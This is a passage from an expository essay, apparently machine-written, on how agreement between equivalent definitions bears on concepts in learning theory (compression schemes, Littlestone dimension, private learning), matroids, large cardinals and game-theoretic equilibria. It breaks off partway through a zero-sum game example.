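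Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. The discarded examples test the rule. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰ ways to keep four or fewer of 1,000 examples, and a rule with an error above 5% fits the remaining examples with probability at most about 7 × 10⁻²³. The chance that any choice yields a rule that is this bad but still fits the remaining examples is therefore at most about 3 in a trillion.

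They also asked whether every learnable class has a compression scheme. Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) proved that it does. Their scheme keeps several small groups of examples, trains a rule on each group, and decides each label by a vote of the rules. Its size is 2^O(d), where d is the VC dimension, and does not depend on the length of the sample.

Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that size O(d) is enough, which is still open. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved a bound of O(d² log² d) in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026). Doubling d squares the old bound but only a little more than quadruples the new one. Google's Cogentic system found the proof without hints for about $344, after starting with a bound of roughly d¹⁶. Zachary Chase posted a proof of the full conjecture, with size d, in *Optimally compressing VC classes* (2022), but replaced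 it with an empty version the next day. Li announced another proof in March, in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions* (2026), but Cai and colleagues still describe the conjecture as unresolved.

Compression size and VC dimension are now known to agree up to a polynomial, an improvement on the earlier exponential bound. The people behind these definitions overlapped, since Warmuth worked on compression and was also one of Blumer's coauthors. But proving that learnable classes are compressible took about thirty years, so Littlestone and Warmuth can hardly have built that result into their definition.

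### Hostile sequences and private data

In *online learning*, an adversary picks the points one at a time. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, and the adversary can then declare the prediction wrong as long as some rule in the class still fits all the labels so far. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. Equivalently, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with points at the nodes and labels on the branches, in which each path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class.

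With thresholds on 1,023 points, the adversary can ask about the middle point, reject the learner's answer, and continue in the half that could still contain the cutoff. This forces ten mistakes. A learner who always sides with the majority of the surviving thresholds makes no more than ten, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the 1,024 possibilities. On an infinite line the adversary never runs out of points, so thresholds there have infinite Littlestone dimension and are impossible to learn online. They are still easy to learn from random examples, because their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label just one point 1 have a Littlestone dimension of 1 even on an infinite line, because the learner can answer 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the point.

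Privacy seems to have little to do with any of this. A randomized learner is *differentially private* if changing one person's example barely changes the probability of any outcome. For two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and every set E of possible outputs,

P(output on S is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(output on S′ is in E) + δ.

Here ε is a small constant and δ is tiny, and neither means what it does in PAC learning. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that a private learner needs at least on the order of log* d examples for a class of Littlestone dimension d. The function log* d counts how many times one must take the logarithm of d to reach 1. It grows so slowly that it is only 5 for a number with almost 20,000 digits, but it has no upper limit, so no private learner can learn thresholds on an infinite line.

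Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse. They take an online learner that makes at most d mistakes and run it on random examples. If it makes all d, it must have found the target, since otherwise an adversary could force another mistake. If it tends to make fewer, they compare runs on separate samples. When two runs end with different rules, a point on which the rules disagree forces one of the runs to make another mistake. Repeating this yields a *globally stable* learner, which returns one particular rule with at least some fixed probability on a fresh sample. To make it private, one can run it on many separate groups of people, so that each person affects only one group's vote, then add a little noise to the vote counts and publish a rule that many groups agree on.

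This equivalence depends on the definition of privacy. Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao found classes of Littlestone dimension 2 that no learner can learn privately if δ must be exactly zero. The equivalence is also only qualitative. For thresholds on 2ᵈ points, an adversary can force about d mistakes, but the number of examples a private learner needs is only polynomial in log* d. Bun and colleagues warn against treating their theorem as an efficient way to convert one kind of learner into the other.

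Two more definitions come from concerns about reproducibility. A *replicable* learner usually returns the same rule when rerun on new data with the same internal coin tosses. *Stability is Stable* (2023) describes one for any class of finite Littlestone dimension d, with a sample size that grows roughly as d¹². *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) reviews a proof that replicability implies privacy, so these definitions are equivalent too. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) adds *list replicability*, in which the learner's answer almost always comes from a short list that doesn't depend on the data.

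Shelah had reached the same boundary in the 1970s through logic. He was classifying mathematical theories, and called a formula *stable* if it can't define arbitrarily long orderings. The formula "x = y" is stable, but "x < y" isn't, since it defines thresholds. In current terms, a formula is stable exactly when its class of rules has finite Littlestone dimension (Hatami and Lalov, 2026, *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*). The dimension is identical to one of Shelah's ranks. Hunter Chase and James Freitag were the first to point this out, in 2018, some thirty years after Littlestone's work. Michael Laskowski had already matched finite VC dimension to another of Shelah's conditions in 1992.

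Shelah and Littlestone can't have been trying to define the same concept, so their agreement is better evidence of a robust notion than most of the agreement in the 1930s. It still isn't evidence that the notion is *the* concept of learning, because, as with randomness, there is more than one group of equivalent definitions. Here, though, it is easy to say what each group describes, because learning from random examples and learning against a hostile opponent are different situations.

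### More labels and other losses

With infinitely many labels, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence. One such class has a rule for each finite set of points, which labels every point in the set with the set's name and every other point "none". A learner can answer "none" everywhere until it sees an example labeled with a set's name, which tells it the whole rule. If the set has enough probability to matter, the learner soon sees such an example. Uniform convergence fails, however. If the target is the rule for the empty set and a million points are equally likely, then after 1,000 examples the rule for the set of all unseen points fits the sample perfectly but is wrong at least 99.9% of the time.

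It took decades to find a dimension that determines whether a class is learnable with any number of labels. Natarajan proposed one in the 1980s that does so when the number of labels is finite. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) constructs an unlearnable class whose Natarajan dimension is 1, and proves that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension, introduced by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is finite. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sample size depends on both dimensions when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Learnability is also not equivalent to compression when there are infinitely many labels. Chirag Pabbaraju found a learnable class of this kind that has no compression scheme of bounded size.

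With general loss functions, which score answers by something other than right or wrong, the definitions can disagree for an even simpler reason. If one option has a lower loss than every other option on every example, the learner can choose it without looking at any data, even if the sample gives a very inaccurate estimate of the other options' losses. The link between private and online learning is also uncertain here. *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* (Jung, Kim and Tewari, 2020) showed that private learning implies online learning for regression, where the labels are real numbers, but left the converse open.

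### A question that set theory leaves open

The most extreme failure is a problem whose learnability the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues presented it in a 2017 preprint, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their result in 2019. In this problem, an unknown distribution assigns probability to at most countably many numbers between 0 and 1. Given a random sample, the learner must return a finite set that contains most of the probability.

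This reduces to a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob a few of them, and Bob must name a finite set that contains all of hers. If the points are whole numbers, she sends the largest and Bob names every number up to it. Suppose instead that her points come from a set of size ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. We can order that set so that each point has only countably many predecessors, and list those predecessors as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice sends her last point, together with whichever of her other points has the highest number on the last point's list. Bob names the last point and everything on its list up to that number. Each larger infinity in the sequence ℵ₂, ℵ₃, … requires one more point, and from ℵ_ω upward, where ℵ_ω is the limit of the sequence, no fixed number is enough.

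The learning problem is solvable exactly when the cardinality of the real numbers is less than ℵ_ω, which ZFC doesn't determine. So no dimension of *finite character* characterizes learnability in this general setting. A dimension has finite character if finitely many points and rules can demonstrate any lower bound on it, as is true of the VC and Littlestone dimensions.

The result depends on counting any mathematical function as a learner. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) replies that no algorithm solves the problem, so its learnability is not undecidable under a stricter definition of learning. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the usual theorem about VC dimension, which also places no computational limits on the learner.

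A more recent independence result concerns a problem closer to ordinary classification. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension 2 for a learner that sees only examples labeled 1 and must return a rule from the class. A randomized learner can succeed, but ZFC doesn't settle whether a deterministic one can. The domain must have at least ℵ_ω points.

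### Large neural networks and the worst case

The definitions equivalent to finite VC dimension share assumptions that their agreement can't test. One is that computing time doesn't matter, although Valiant wanted learning to be feasible. A modest number of examples contains enough information to learn small Boolean formulas, but Michael Kearns and Valiant later showed that an efficient learner for such formulas would also yield an efficient way to factor certain large numbers.

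The definitions also require success on every distribution. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained standard neural networks on images with random labels, and the networks fitted those labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified new images well. A guarantee that depends only on the class of rules and the sample size must hold in both cases, so it can't ensure good performance in either or explain why the networks succeeded with the true labels.

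Defenders can reply that an infinite or very large VC dimension rules out only a guarantee for all distributions, not success on the distributions that occur in practice. For example, rules that divide a space with a flat boundary have infinite VC dimension when the space has infinitely many dimensions. But if the data, scaled to length 1, leave a gap of width γ around the boundary, a simple learner can compress them to on the order of 1/γ² examples. For γ = 0.1 this is on the order of a hundred, however many dimensions there are. The guarantee comes from the data and the rule the learner found, not from the whole class of rules.

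In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson extended this defense to deep learning, arguing that existing theory can explain the success of very large networks if it allows for a preference for simple rules within a flexible class, instead of just counting what the class could fit. The findings of Mingard and colleagues on random networks also support his argument, subject to Sterkenburg's objection about relying on one compression algorithm. Another difficulty is that a short description of a trained network can certify that it will do well on new data from the same source, but doesn't explain why training found a network with a short description.

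## Matroids and other structures with many equivalent sets of axioms

A *matroid* records which subsets of a finite set are independent, whether its members are vectors, graph edges or something else. Mathematicians can define matroids in "hundreds of different ways", according to *An axiomatization of matroids and oriented matroids as conditional independence models* (2023). Having so many definitions is a good reason to study matroids, but it is much weaker evidence that they capture what people mean by "independent".

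### Five vectors and five edges

Consider five vectors in three-dimensional space:

a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 0, 0), c = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 1, 0), e = (2, 2, 0)

A set of vectors is independent if none of them is a combination of the others. The set bcd is dependent because d = b + c, and de is dependent because e = 2d.

A graph with four points and five edges gives the same matroid as the vectors. Edge b joins points 1 and 2, c joins 2 and 3, d and e both join 1 and 3, and a joins 3 and 4. A set of edges is independent if it contains no closed loop. The edges b, c and d form a loop, and so do d and e. The same 20 of the 32 possible subsets are independent for the vectors and for the graph. *The geometry of geometries* (2021) uses this matroid as its running example.

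A matroid's independent sets must satisfy three axioms:

1. The empty set is independent.
2. Every subset of an independent set is independent.
3. If I and J are independent and J is larger, we can add some element of J to I and get a larger independent set.

For example, if I is {d} and J is {c, e}, we can add c to I, though not e.

Other descriptions contain the same information:

| Description | In the example | How to recover the independent sets |
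|---|---|---|
| Bases, the maximal independent sets | abc, abd, abe, acd, ace | Take all subsets of bases |
| Circuits, the minimal dependent sets | de, bcd, bce | Take every set that contains no circuit |
| Rank, the size of the largest independent set inside a given set | de has rank 1, bcde has rank 2 | Take every set whose rank equals its size |
| Closure, a set plus everything that depends on it | d has closure de, bc has closure bcde | Take every set with no element in the closure of the rest |

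Each description also has its own axioms. The main axiom for bases is exchange: if we remove from one base an element that a second base lacks, some element of the second base can replace it. The main axiom for circuits is elimination: if two circuits share an element, the other elements of the two circuits together contain a circuit. Here bcd and bce share b, and the other elements c, d and e contain the circuit de.

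Garrett Birkhoff coined the word *cryptomorphism* for an equivalence between sets of axioms that don't obviously describe the same thing. *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics* (2014) calls such equivalences in matroid theory frustrating at first but eventually indispensable.

Some of the descriptions have much less in common than bases and circuits do. We can write each base as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the elements it contains and 0 for the others, so abc becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). In the example, the five points are the corners of a square-based pyramid, and each of its eight edges joins two bases that differ by a single swap. In general, a collection of such points comes from a matroid exactly when every edge of the shape they form joins two points that differ by a single swap. If the only proposed bases are ab and cd, the shape is a line segment whose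 ends differ by two swaps. Exchange fails too, because replacing a in ab with c or d gives bc or bd, and neither is on the list. *Matroid theory for algebraic geometers* (2014) derives this description from symmetries that algebraic geometers study, which have no obvious connection with loops in graphs.

### Two discoveries in one year

Hassler Whitney introduced matroids in 1935 as a common generalization of linear independence and circuits in graphs. Takeo Nakasawa, working in Japan, published an equivalent theory the same year. His first paper, *Zur Axiomatik der linearen Abhängigkeit. I* (reprinted 2009), adapts a calculus that Gerhard Thomsen had used for elementary geometry. *Simple Matroids and Alfred North Whitehead's theory of dimension (1906)* (2026) reports that Nakasawa explicitly connected his theory to Whitney's in 1936. It also finds counterparts of the basic matroid concepts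 in Whitehead's work, but no evidence that Whitehead influenced Whitney or Nakasawa. *Tropical Moduli Space of Rational Graphically Stable Curves* (2019) names Bartel van der Waerden as a third independent discoverer in the 1930s.

These mathematicians had less contact with one another than the logicians at Princeton did, but they were also less likely to disagree. Linear dependence already had an exact definition, and anyone looking for its basic rules would probably find similar ones. Whitney's observation that cycles in graphs obey the same rules is stronger evidence that the structure matters than the agreement between these mathematicians.

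### When the axioms disagree on infinite sets

The descriptions in the table stop agreeing if we allow infinite collections without otherwise changing the axioms. For instance, the finite subsets of an infinite set satisfy all three independence axioms, but none of them is maximal, so there are no bases.

Rank fails in a different way, because it can't distinguish some structures that have different independent sets. Pendavingh (2010), in *Relative rank axioms for infinite matroids*, compares two structures on the whole numbers. Every set is independent in the first, and every set except the set of all whole numbers is independent in the second. In both, the rank of a finite set is its size and the rank of an infinite set is infinite.

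The traditional remedy was to add an axiom that an infinite set is independent whenever all its finite subsets are. This excludes the second structure, but it also leaves some infinite matroids without a *dual*. Every finite matroid has a dual, whose bases are the complements of the original bases. In the five-element example, the dual's bases are de, ce, cd, be and bd. Whitney used duals to characterize the graphs that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings. On the whole numbers, there is a matroid in which each single number is a base. The bases of its dual are all the sets that omit exactly one number, so the dual is the structure that the extra axiom excludes.

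In 1966 Richard Rado asked for a theory of infinite matroids that kept duality. Several people proposed definitions, and Denis Higgs alone studied at least half a dozen. None had axioms like those for finite matroids, and many mathematicians came to believe the problem had no solution. Bruhn, Diestel and colleagues solved it in *Axioms for infinite matroids* (2010) with five equivalent sets of axioms, one each for independent sets, bases, circuits, closure and rank.

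They replaced the third axiom, which compares the sizes of two independent sets, because that comparison is too crude when both are infinite. The new axiom requires only that we can enlarge any non-maximal independent set by adding some element of any maximal one. They also added an axiom that, within any part of the collection, every independent set extends to a maximal one. For rank, they used *relative rank*, which measures how much a set adds to one of its subsets. This distinguishes Pendavingh's two structures, because adding the last missing whole number to all the others raises the rank by 1 in the first and by 0 in the second.

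Circuits needed a stronger elimination axiom. Higgs had considered graphs in which both finite loops and paths that are infinite in both directions count as circuits. In one such graph, these circuits satisfy the usual elimination axiom, which applies to two circuits at a time, but the corresponding independent sets violate the new third axiom. The stronger version eliminates many elements at once and rules this graph out.

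Agreement was a useful test here because proofs about finite matroids switch freely between descriptions, such as bases and circuits. Bruhn and Diestel (2010) point out in *Infinite matroids in graphs* that Higgs's definition lacked axioms for these descriptions, which made it hard to extend the proofs even where the results might have been true. A definition with axioms for bases but not for circuits would have caused the same difficulty.

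But Bruhn and colleagues designed the five systems to agree. An early version of their paper had only four, and Pendavingh supplied the rank axioms separately. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence, as with quantum Turing machines. James Oxley had already found a better reason to accept the definition. He proved that if a theory matches the finite theory on finite sets and has duality and the usual ways of forming smaller matroids, it can include only structures that Higgs had called B-matroids. Bruhn and colleagues showed that their axioms describe exactly the B-matroids.

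Even this doesn't make the definition unique. A matroid is *tame* if each of its circuits has only finitely many elements in common with each circuit of its dual. The tame matroids form a smaller class that also keeps duality, and Bruhn and colleagues acknowledge that this class solves Rado's problem too. Tame matroids are easier to work with, but the larger class includes everything that Rado's requirements allow. *A Cantor-Bernstein theorem for infinite matroids* (2020) uses the larger class.

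### Diversity in set theory

Set theorists have used equivalent definitions to argue that a concept is natural. An uncountable cardinal is an infinite size larger than that of the set of whole numbers. An uncountable cardinal κ is *weakly compact* if, whenever the pairs of elements in a set of size κ are colored red or blue, there is a subset of size κ whose pairs all have the same color. Frank Ramsey proved that countably infinite sets have this property, but the standard axioms don't prove that any uncountable set does.

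Other definitions of weak compactness concern logics with infinitely long sentences, paths through trees, and the limits of what formulas can describe. In *The evolution of large cardinal axioms in set theory* (1978), Akihiro Kanamori and Menachem Magidor called these characterizations "good evidence for the naturalness and efficacy of the concept". Maddy named this rule of thumb "diversity" in 1988 and recalled that people had made similar arguments for general recursiveness.

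The definition in terms of trees requires that every tree with κ levels, each with fewer than κ points, has a path through all the levels. This condition, called the tree property, is equivalent to weak compactness only if κ is *inaccessible*, which roughly means that the usual operations on smaller sets can't produce a set of size κ. William Mitchell showed that the second uncountable cardinal, ℵ₂, can have the tree property, assuming that weakly compact cardinals are consistent, but ℵ₂ is never weakly compact. The definitions therefore agree only in a limited domain, just as having equal sides and having equal angles are equivalent for triangles but not for polygons in general.

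Kanamori and Magidor thought another list of equivalences was "much deeper", the one for *zero-sharp*, a set of whole numbers that encodes how far Gödel's constructible universe falls short of the full universe of sets. The existence of zero-sharp is equivalent to the assumption that one player can always win certain infinite games, and to the existence of a certain kind of mapping that preserves all first-order truths. Zero-sharp exists if there is a *measurable cardinal*, which is much larger than the first weakly compact cardinal. Maddy counts this as support for the axiom that measurable cardinals exist.

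The equivalences alone can't show that such things exist. If the idea of a weakly compact cardinal turned out to be contradictory, its definitions would all still be equivalent, because nothing would satisfy any of them. Maddy notes that Jack Silver, who developed the theory of zero-sharp, later tried to prove measurable cardinals inconsistent. Her argument for measurable cardinals relies on much more than diversity, including the theorems they yield about sets of real numbers and the failure of repeated attempts to refute them.

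### Which equivalences count

The number of equivalent definitions means little by itself. Anyone can lengthen the list without learning anything, for example by defining a matroid by its dependent sets or by the complements of its bases. A difficult proof of equivalence isn't enough either. We could call a matroid a "Fermat matroid" if xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. Every matroid is then a Fermat matroid, and proving it took more than 350 years, but the result has nothing to do with matroids.

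It is more informative to ask whether people wanted each description for its own sake. One such description of matroids comes from optimization. Suppose each element has a value, and we want an independent set with the highest total. A *greedy* method repeatedly adds the most valuable remaining element that keeps the set independent. By a theorem usually credited to Rado and Edmonds, a collection of sets that satisfies the first two independence axioms is a matroid exactly when the greedy method works for every assignment of values. Someone who wants to know when the greedy method is safe has a reason to care about this result even if they have never heard of Whitney.

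Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that if a surprising mathematical statement is sufficiently natural, it won't be true unless there is a reason. For the greedy method, the reason is that the third axiom prevents an early choice from blocking a larger set later. This explains why the two descriptions agree, but it doesn't show that either matches an informal concept. Naturalness is hard to define, and Venturi (2019), in *On the naturalness of new axioms in set theory*, suggests that judging it requires looking at how a theory developed.

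The everyday idea of independence includes cases that matroids leave out. For example, let x be the result of one coin toss, y the result of a second, and z a record of both. In probability theory, x and y are independent, but neither is independent of z. The set {z} is smaller than {x, y}, but adding x or y to it would make it dependent, which violates the third axiom. The greedy method also fails. If z is worth 3 and the others are worth 2 each, it takes z and stops at 3, although x and y together are worth 4.

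Matroids are too general to capture linear independence. Peter Nelson proved in 2016 that the proportion of matroids that come from a set of vectors tends to zero as the number of elements grows.

Neither result counts against Whitney, who wanted a theory that covered both vectors and graphs. But if someone had offered matroids as a definition of independence in general, comparing the hundreds of equivalent definitions would not have revealed the mistake, since they all exclude the coins. In Chen's terms, the agreement is evidence of fruitfulness and not of correctness. The infinite case is different because Rado and others had no everyday concept of an infinite matroid to match. They wanted a theory with certain features, including equivalent descriptions, so the agreement was one of their aims.

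## Rational play in games, from Nash refinements to correlated equilibrium

Rado listed what he wanted from infinite matroids, and mathematicians eventually found a definition that met his requirements. Game theorists also set requirements for rational play, the informal idea of choosing sensibly when the outcome also depends on other people trying to do the same. Their requirements led to a series of rival definitions. However, several arguments with quite different starting points lead to the same definition, correlated equilibrium.

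### An equilibrium with an empty threat

A *strategy* is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise in a game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, which John Nash defined in 1950, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Players may choose their strategies at random, in which case doing better means getting a higher expected payoff. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

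Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm has to itself. If the company stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, in which each firm loses 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the company enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the company stays out because the incumbent plans to start a price war. This plan costs the incumbent nothing as long as the company stays out. But if the company did enter, the incumbent would do better by sharing, so its threat is not credible.

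### What each refinement excludes

In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' strategies must also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a later part of the game that can stand as a game by itself, such as the incumbent's decision after entry. A price war isn't the incumbent's best choice there, so this refinement excludes the empty threat to start one.

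Subgame perfection has no effect when everyone moves at once, because the game has no later parts. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, although B never does better than A. Selten's *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* (1975) excludes it by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. Each strategy must remain a best reply under some pattern of arbitrarily rare mistakes in which every action has a positive probability. Here, any chance that the other person plays A by mistake makes A the better choice.

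But "some pattern" leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose we add an action C that is worse than A and B whatever the other person does. Both players receive the payoff shown:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| C | −10 | −5 | −20 |

If the other player usually plays B but plays A and C by mistake 1% of the time each, A has an expected payoff of −0.09 and B has −0.05, so B is better than A. Both players choosing B is therefore trembling-hand perfect, but this depends on mistakes involving C, which nobody would choose on purpose. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) requires mistakes that lower a player's payoff more to be much rarer than mistakes that lower it less. Against someone who plays B, playing C by mistake lowers the payoff by 5, while playing A by mistake lowers it by almost nothing. If C is a hundred times rarer than A, the expected payoffs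 become 0.009 for A and −0.0005 for B, so B is no longer a best reply. The two refinements therefore give different answers about whether B is a reasonable choice.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 to deal with hidden moves. Suppose the company can enter with a large or a small factory, and the incumbent can't tell which. No subgame starts at the incumbent's decision, so subgame perfection allows the empty threat again. Kreps and Wilson require players to have beliefs about what has happened, even at points they don't expect to reach, and to choose the best action given those beliefs. If sharing is better against either factory, a price war is never the best action, whatever the incumbent believes. Yet their definition allows both players to choose B in the first version of the A–B game, since each is certain that the other will choose B.

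*On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) selects sets of equilibria instead of single ones. A *stable set* is, roughly, a smallest set of equilibria such that every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes leaves some equilibrium close to the set. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or play on. If she plays on, they separately choose opera or football. Ann gets 3 and Bob 1 if both choose opera, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3 if both choose football, and both get nothing if their choices differ. In one sequential equilibrium, Ann takes the 2 because Bob plans to choose football. But Ann would never give up 2 to choose football, which gives her at most 1. If she plays on, Bob should infer that she will choose opera, and choose it too. The stable set contains only the equilibrium in which Ann plays on and both choose opera.

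### Why the requirements did not settle the matter

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to satisfy three conditions. Backward induction requires sensible choices at every later stage. Iterated dominance requires a solution to survive the deletion of dominated strategies, one after another. Invariance requires that a solution not depend on inessential details, such as whether a player makes a choice in one step or two.

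No single equilibrium can always satisfy even the second condition. Consider this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Top is always better than Middle and Bottom. If we delete Middle first, Right is never worse than Left for the column player and sometimes better, so we delete Left, which leaves Top and Right. If we delete Bottom first, the same reasoning deletes Right and leaves Top and Left. A solution consistent with both orders of deletion has to include both equilibria, which is why Kohlberg and Mertens used sets of equilibria as solutions.

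Some of the sets Kohlberg and Mertens defined guaranteed backward induction but could contain dominated strategies, while their stable sets avoided dominated strategies but could fail backward induction. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, gave a definition that meets all their requirements. Mertens had already proposed a more demanding one, so the requirements don't determine a unique definition.

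The requirements also reflect different ideas about unexpected moves. Bob treats Ann's refusal of the 2 as deliberate and draws a conclusion about her plans, whereas Selten treats unexpected moves as mistakes. A theorist who thinks people often make mistakes has little reason to accept Bob's inference.

### A mediator in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight:

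| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the game's three Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, both randomize. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving yields 6q + 2(1 − q) and going straight yields 7q. These are equal when q = 2/3, so each driver has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

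Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. Each driver can expect (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 if both obey. Neither gains by disobeying:

- A driver told to swerve knows that the mediator is equally likely to have told the other driver to swerve or to go straight. Obeying yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.
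- A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. Obeying yields 7, and swerving yields 6.

In general, a probability distribution p over outcomes is a *correlated equilibrium* if, for every player and every pair of actions a and b,

Σ p(a, o) [u(a, o) − u(b, o)] ≥ 0

where o stands for the other players' actions and u for the player's payoff. The inequality means that someone told to play a can't gain by playing b. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the converse fails. The mediator gives the two drivers a total of 10, and no lottery over the three Nash equilibria can give them more than 9⅓.

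### Signals, beliefs and regret

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. In his version, players receive signals that may be related, such as partial information about the same roll of a die, and choose how to respond. A signal can reveal more than a recommended action does, but the same distributions over outcomes are possible in equilibrium. This is because an action that is best after each of several signals is also best for a player who knows only that one of them arrived.

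Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, arrives at the same concept without a mediator. He describes each possible state of the world completely, including what every player does and knows. All players start with the same probabilities for these states, called a *common prior*, and then learn different things. If every player maximizes expected payoff in every state, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise this way. The probabilities describe what players don't know about each other, so no player has to randomize.

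These two routes are not independent. They have the same author, who notes that the later setup is formally identical to the 1974 one, with players' knowledge in place of their signals. The later work's contribution was an interpretation under which correlated equilibrium describes ordinary rational choice.

The third route describes players who learn by repeating a game. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if players make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions and choose the best reply, the long-run frequencies of outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the opponent swerves in about 70% of the rounds where the forecast probability of swerving is 70%. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a simpler rule that leads to the same set. After each round, a player calculates how much better each alternative would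 have done if the player had chosen it every time they

used their latest action. The player switches to each alternative with probability proportional to this difference, called regret, and otherwise repeats the action.

Suppose the three outcomes without a crash each occur 1,000 times in 3,000 rounds of Chicken. A driver swerved in 2,000 of those rounds and earned 8,000 in them, but would have earned 7,000 by going straight, so the driver has no regret about swerving. This is the mediator's calculation with frequencies instead of probabilities. The no-regret condition is the same inequality that defines correlated equilibrium, so it's unsurprising that the two coincide. Hart and Mas-Colell still had to prove that players can eliminate their regrets by following a simple rule, even without knowing each other's payoffs.

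The result also depends on what kind of regret the players minimize. If they compare their record only with playing one fixed action in every round, the frequencies approach the larger set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl 2026) gives an example in which a player uses a dominated action half the time. The player's first action yields 4 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, the second always yields 2, and the third always yields 3. Half the time the outcome is the first action and left, a quarter of the time the second and left, and a quarter of the time the second and right. The average payoff is 3, and no fixed action would have done better, but replacing the second action with the third every time would have raised the average to 3.5.

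The learning results don't confirm Aumann's claim about rationality, because his players reason about what others know and players who minimize regret don't need to. The agreement also concerns only the average of their play over many rounds, not any player's reasons in a particular round. That average approaches the set of correlated equilibria but can keep moving within it.

### Rationalizability

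Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately published a weaker concept, *rationalizability*, in 1984. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do. That belief may give weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Beliefs don't have to be correct or match anyone else's. In Chicken, every outcome is rationalizable, including the crash, because each driver may go straight believing that the other will swerve.

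With two players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. A mixture of actions can dominate an action that no single action dominates. Suppose one action yields 3 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, and a second yields the reverse. Tossing a coin between them yields 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does, so a third action that always yields 1 is never a best reply.

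With three or more players, the equivalence between rationalizability and repeated elimination depends on what a player may believe about the others. Bernheim and Pearce required players to treat the others' choices as independent, which can rule out strategies that survive elimination. If players may believe that the others' choices are correlated, the equivalence holds. Aumann saw no reason to forbid such beliefs. For instance, a player may expect two opponents to act alike because they went to the same business school, without knowing what it taught them. Tan and Werlang later studied how rationalizability and repeated elimination relate to assumptions about players' beliefs, including independence.

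Bernheim and Pearce's agreement is good evidence that they had identified what follows from *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) notes that this characterization of rationalizability needs no common prior, whereas the one for correlated equilibrium does. Moving from rationalizability to correlated equilibrium therefore depends on an assumption about where beliefs come from.

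### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the only part of his model that didn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He argued that probabilities differ from tastes, because people can consult an expert about probabilities and criticize each other for wishful thinking. In his view, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

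He also showed what happens without this assumption. In the following game, the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

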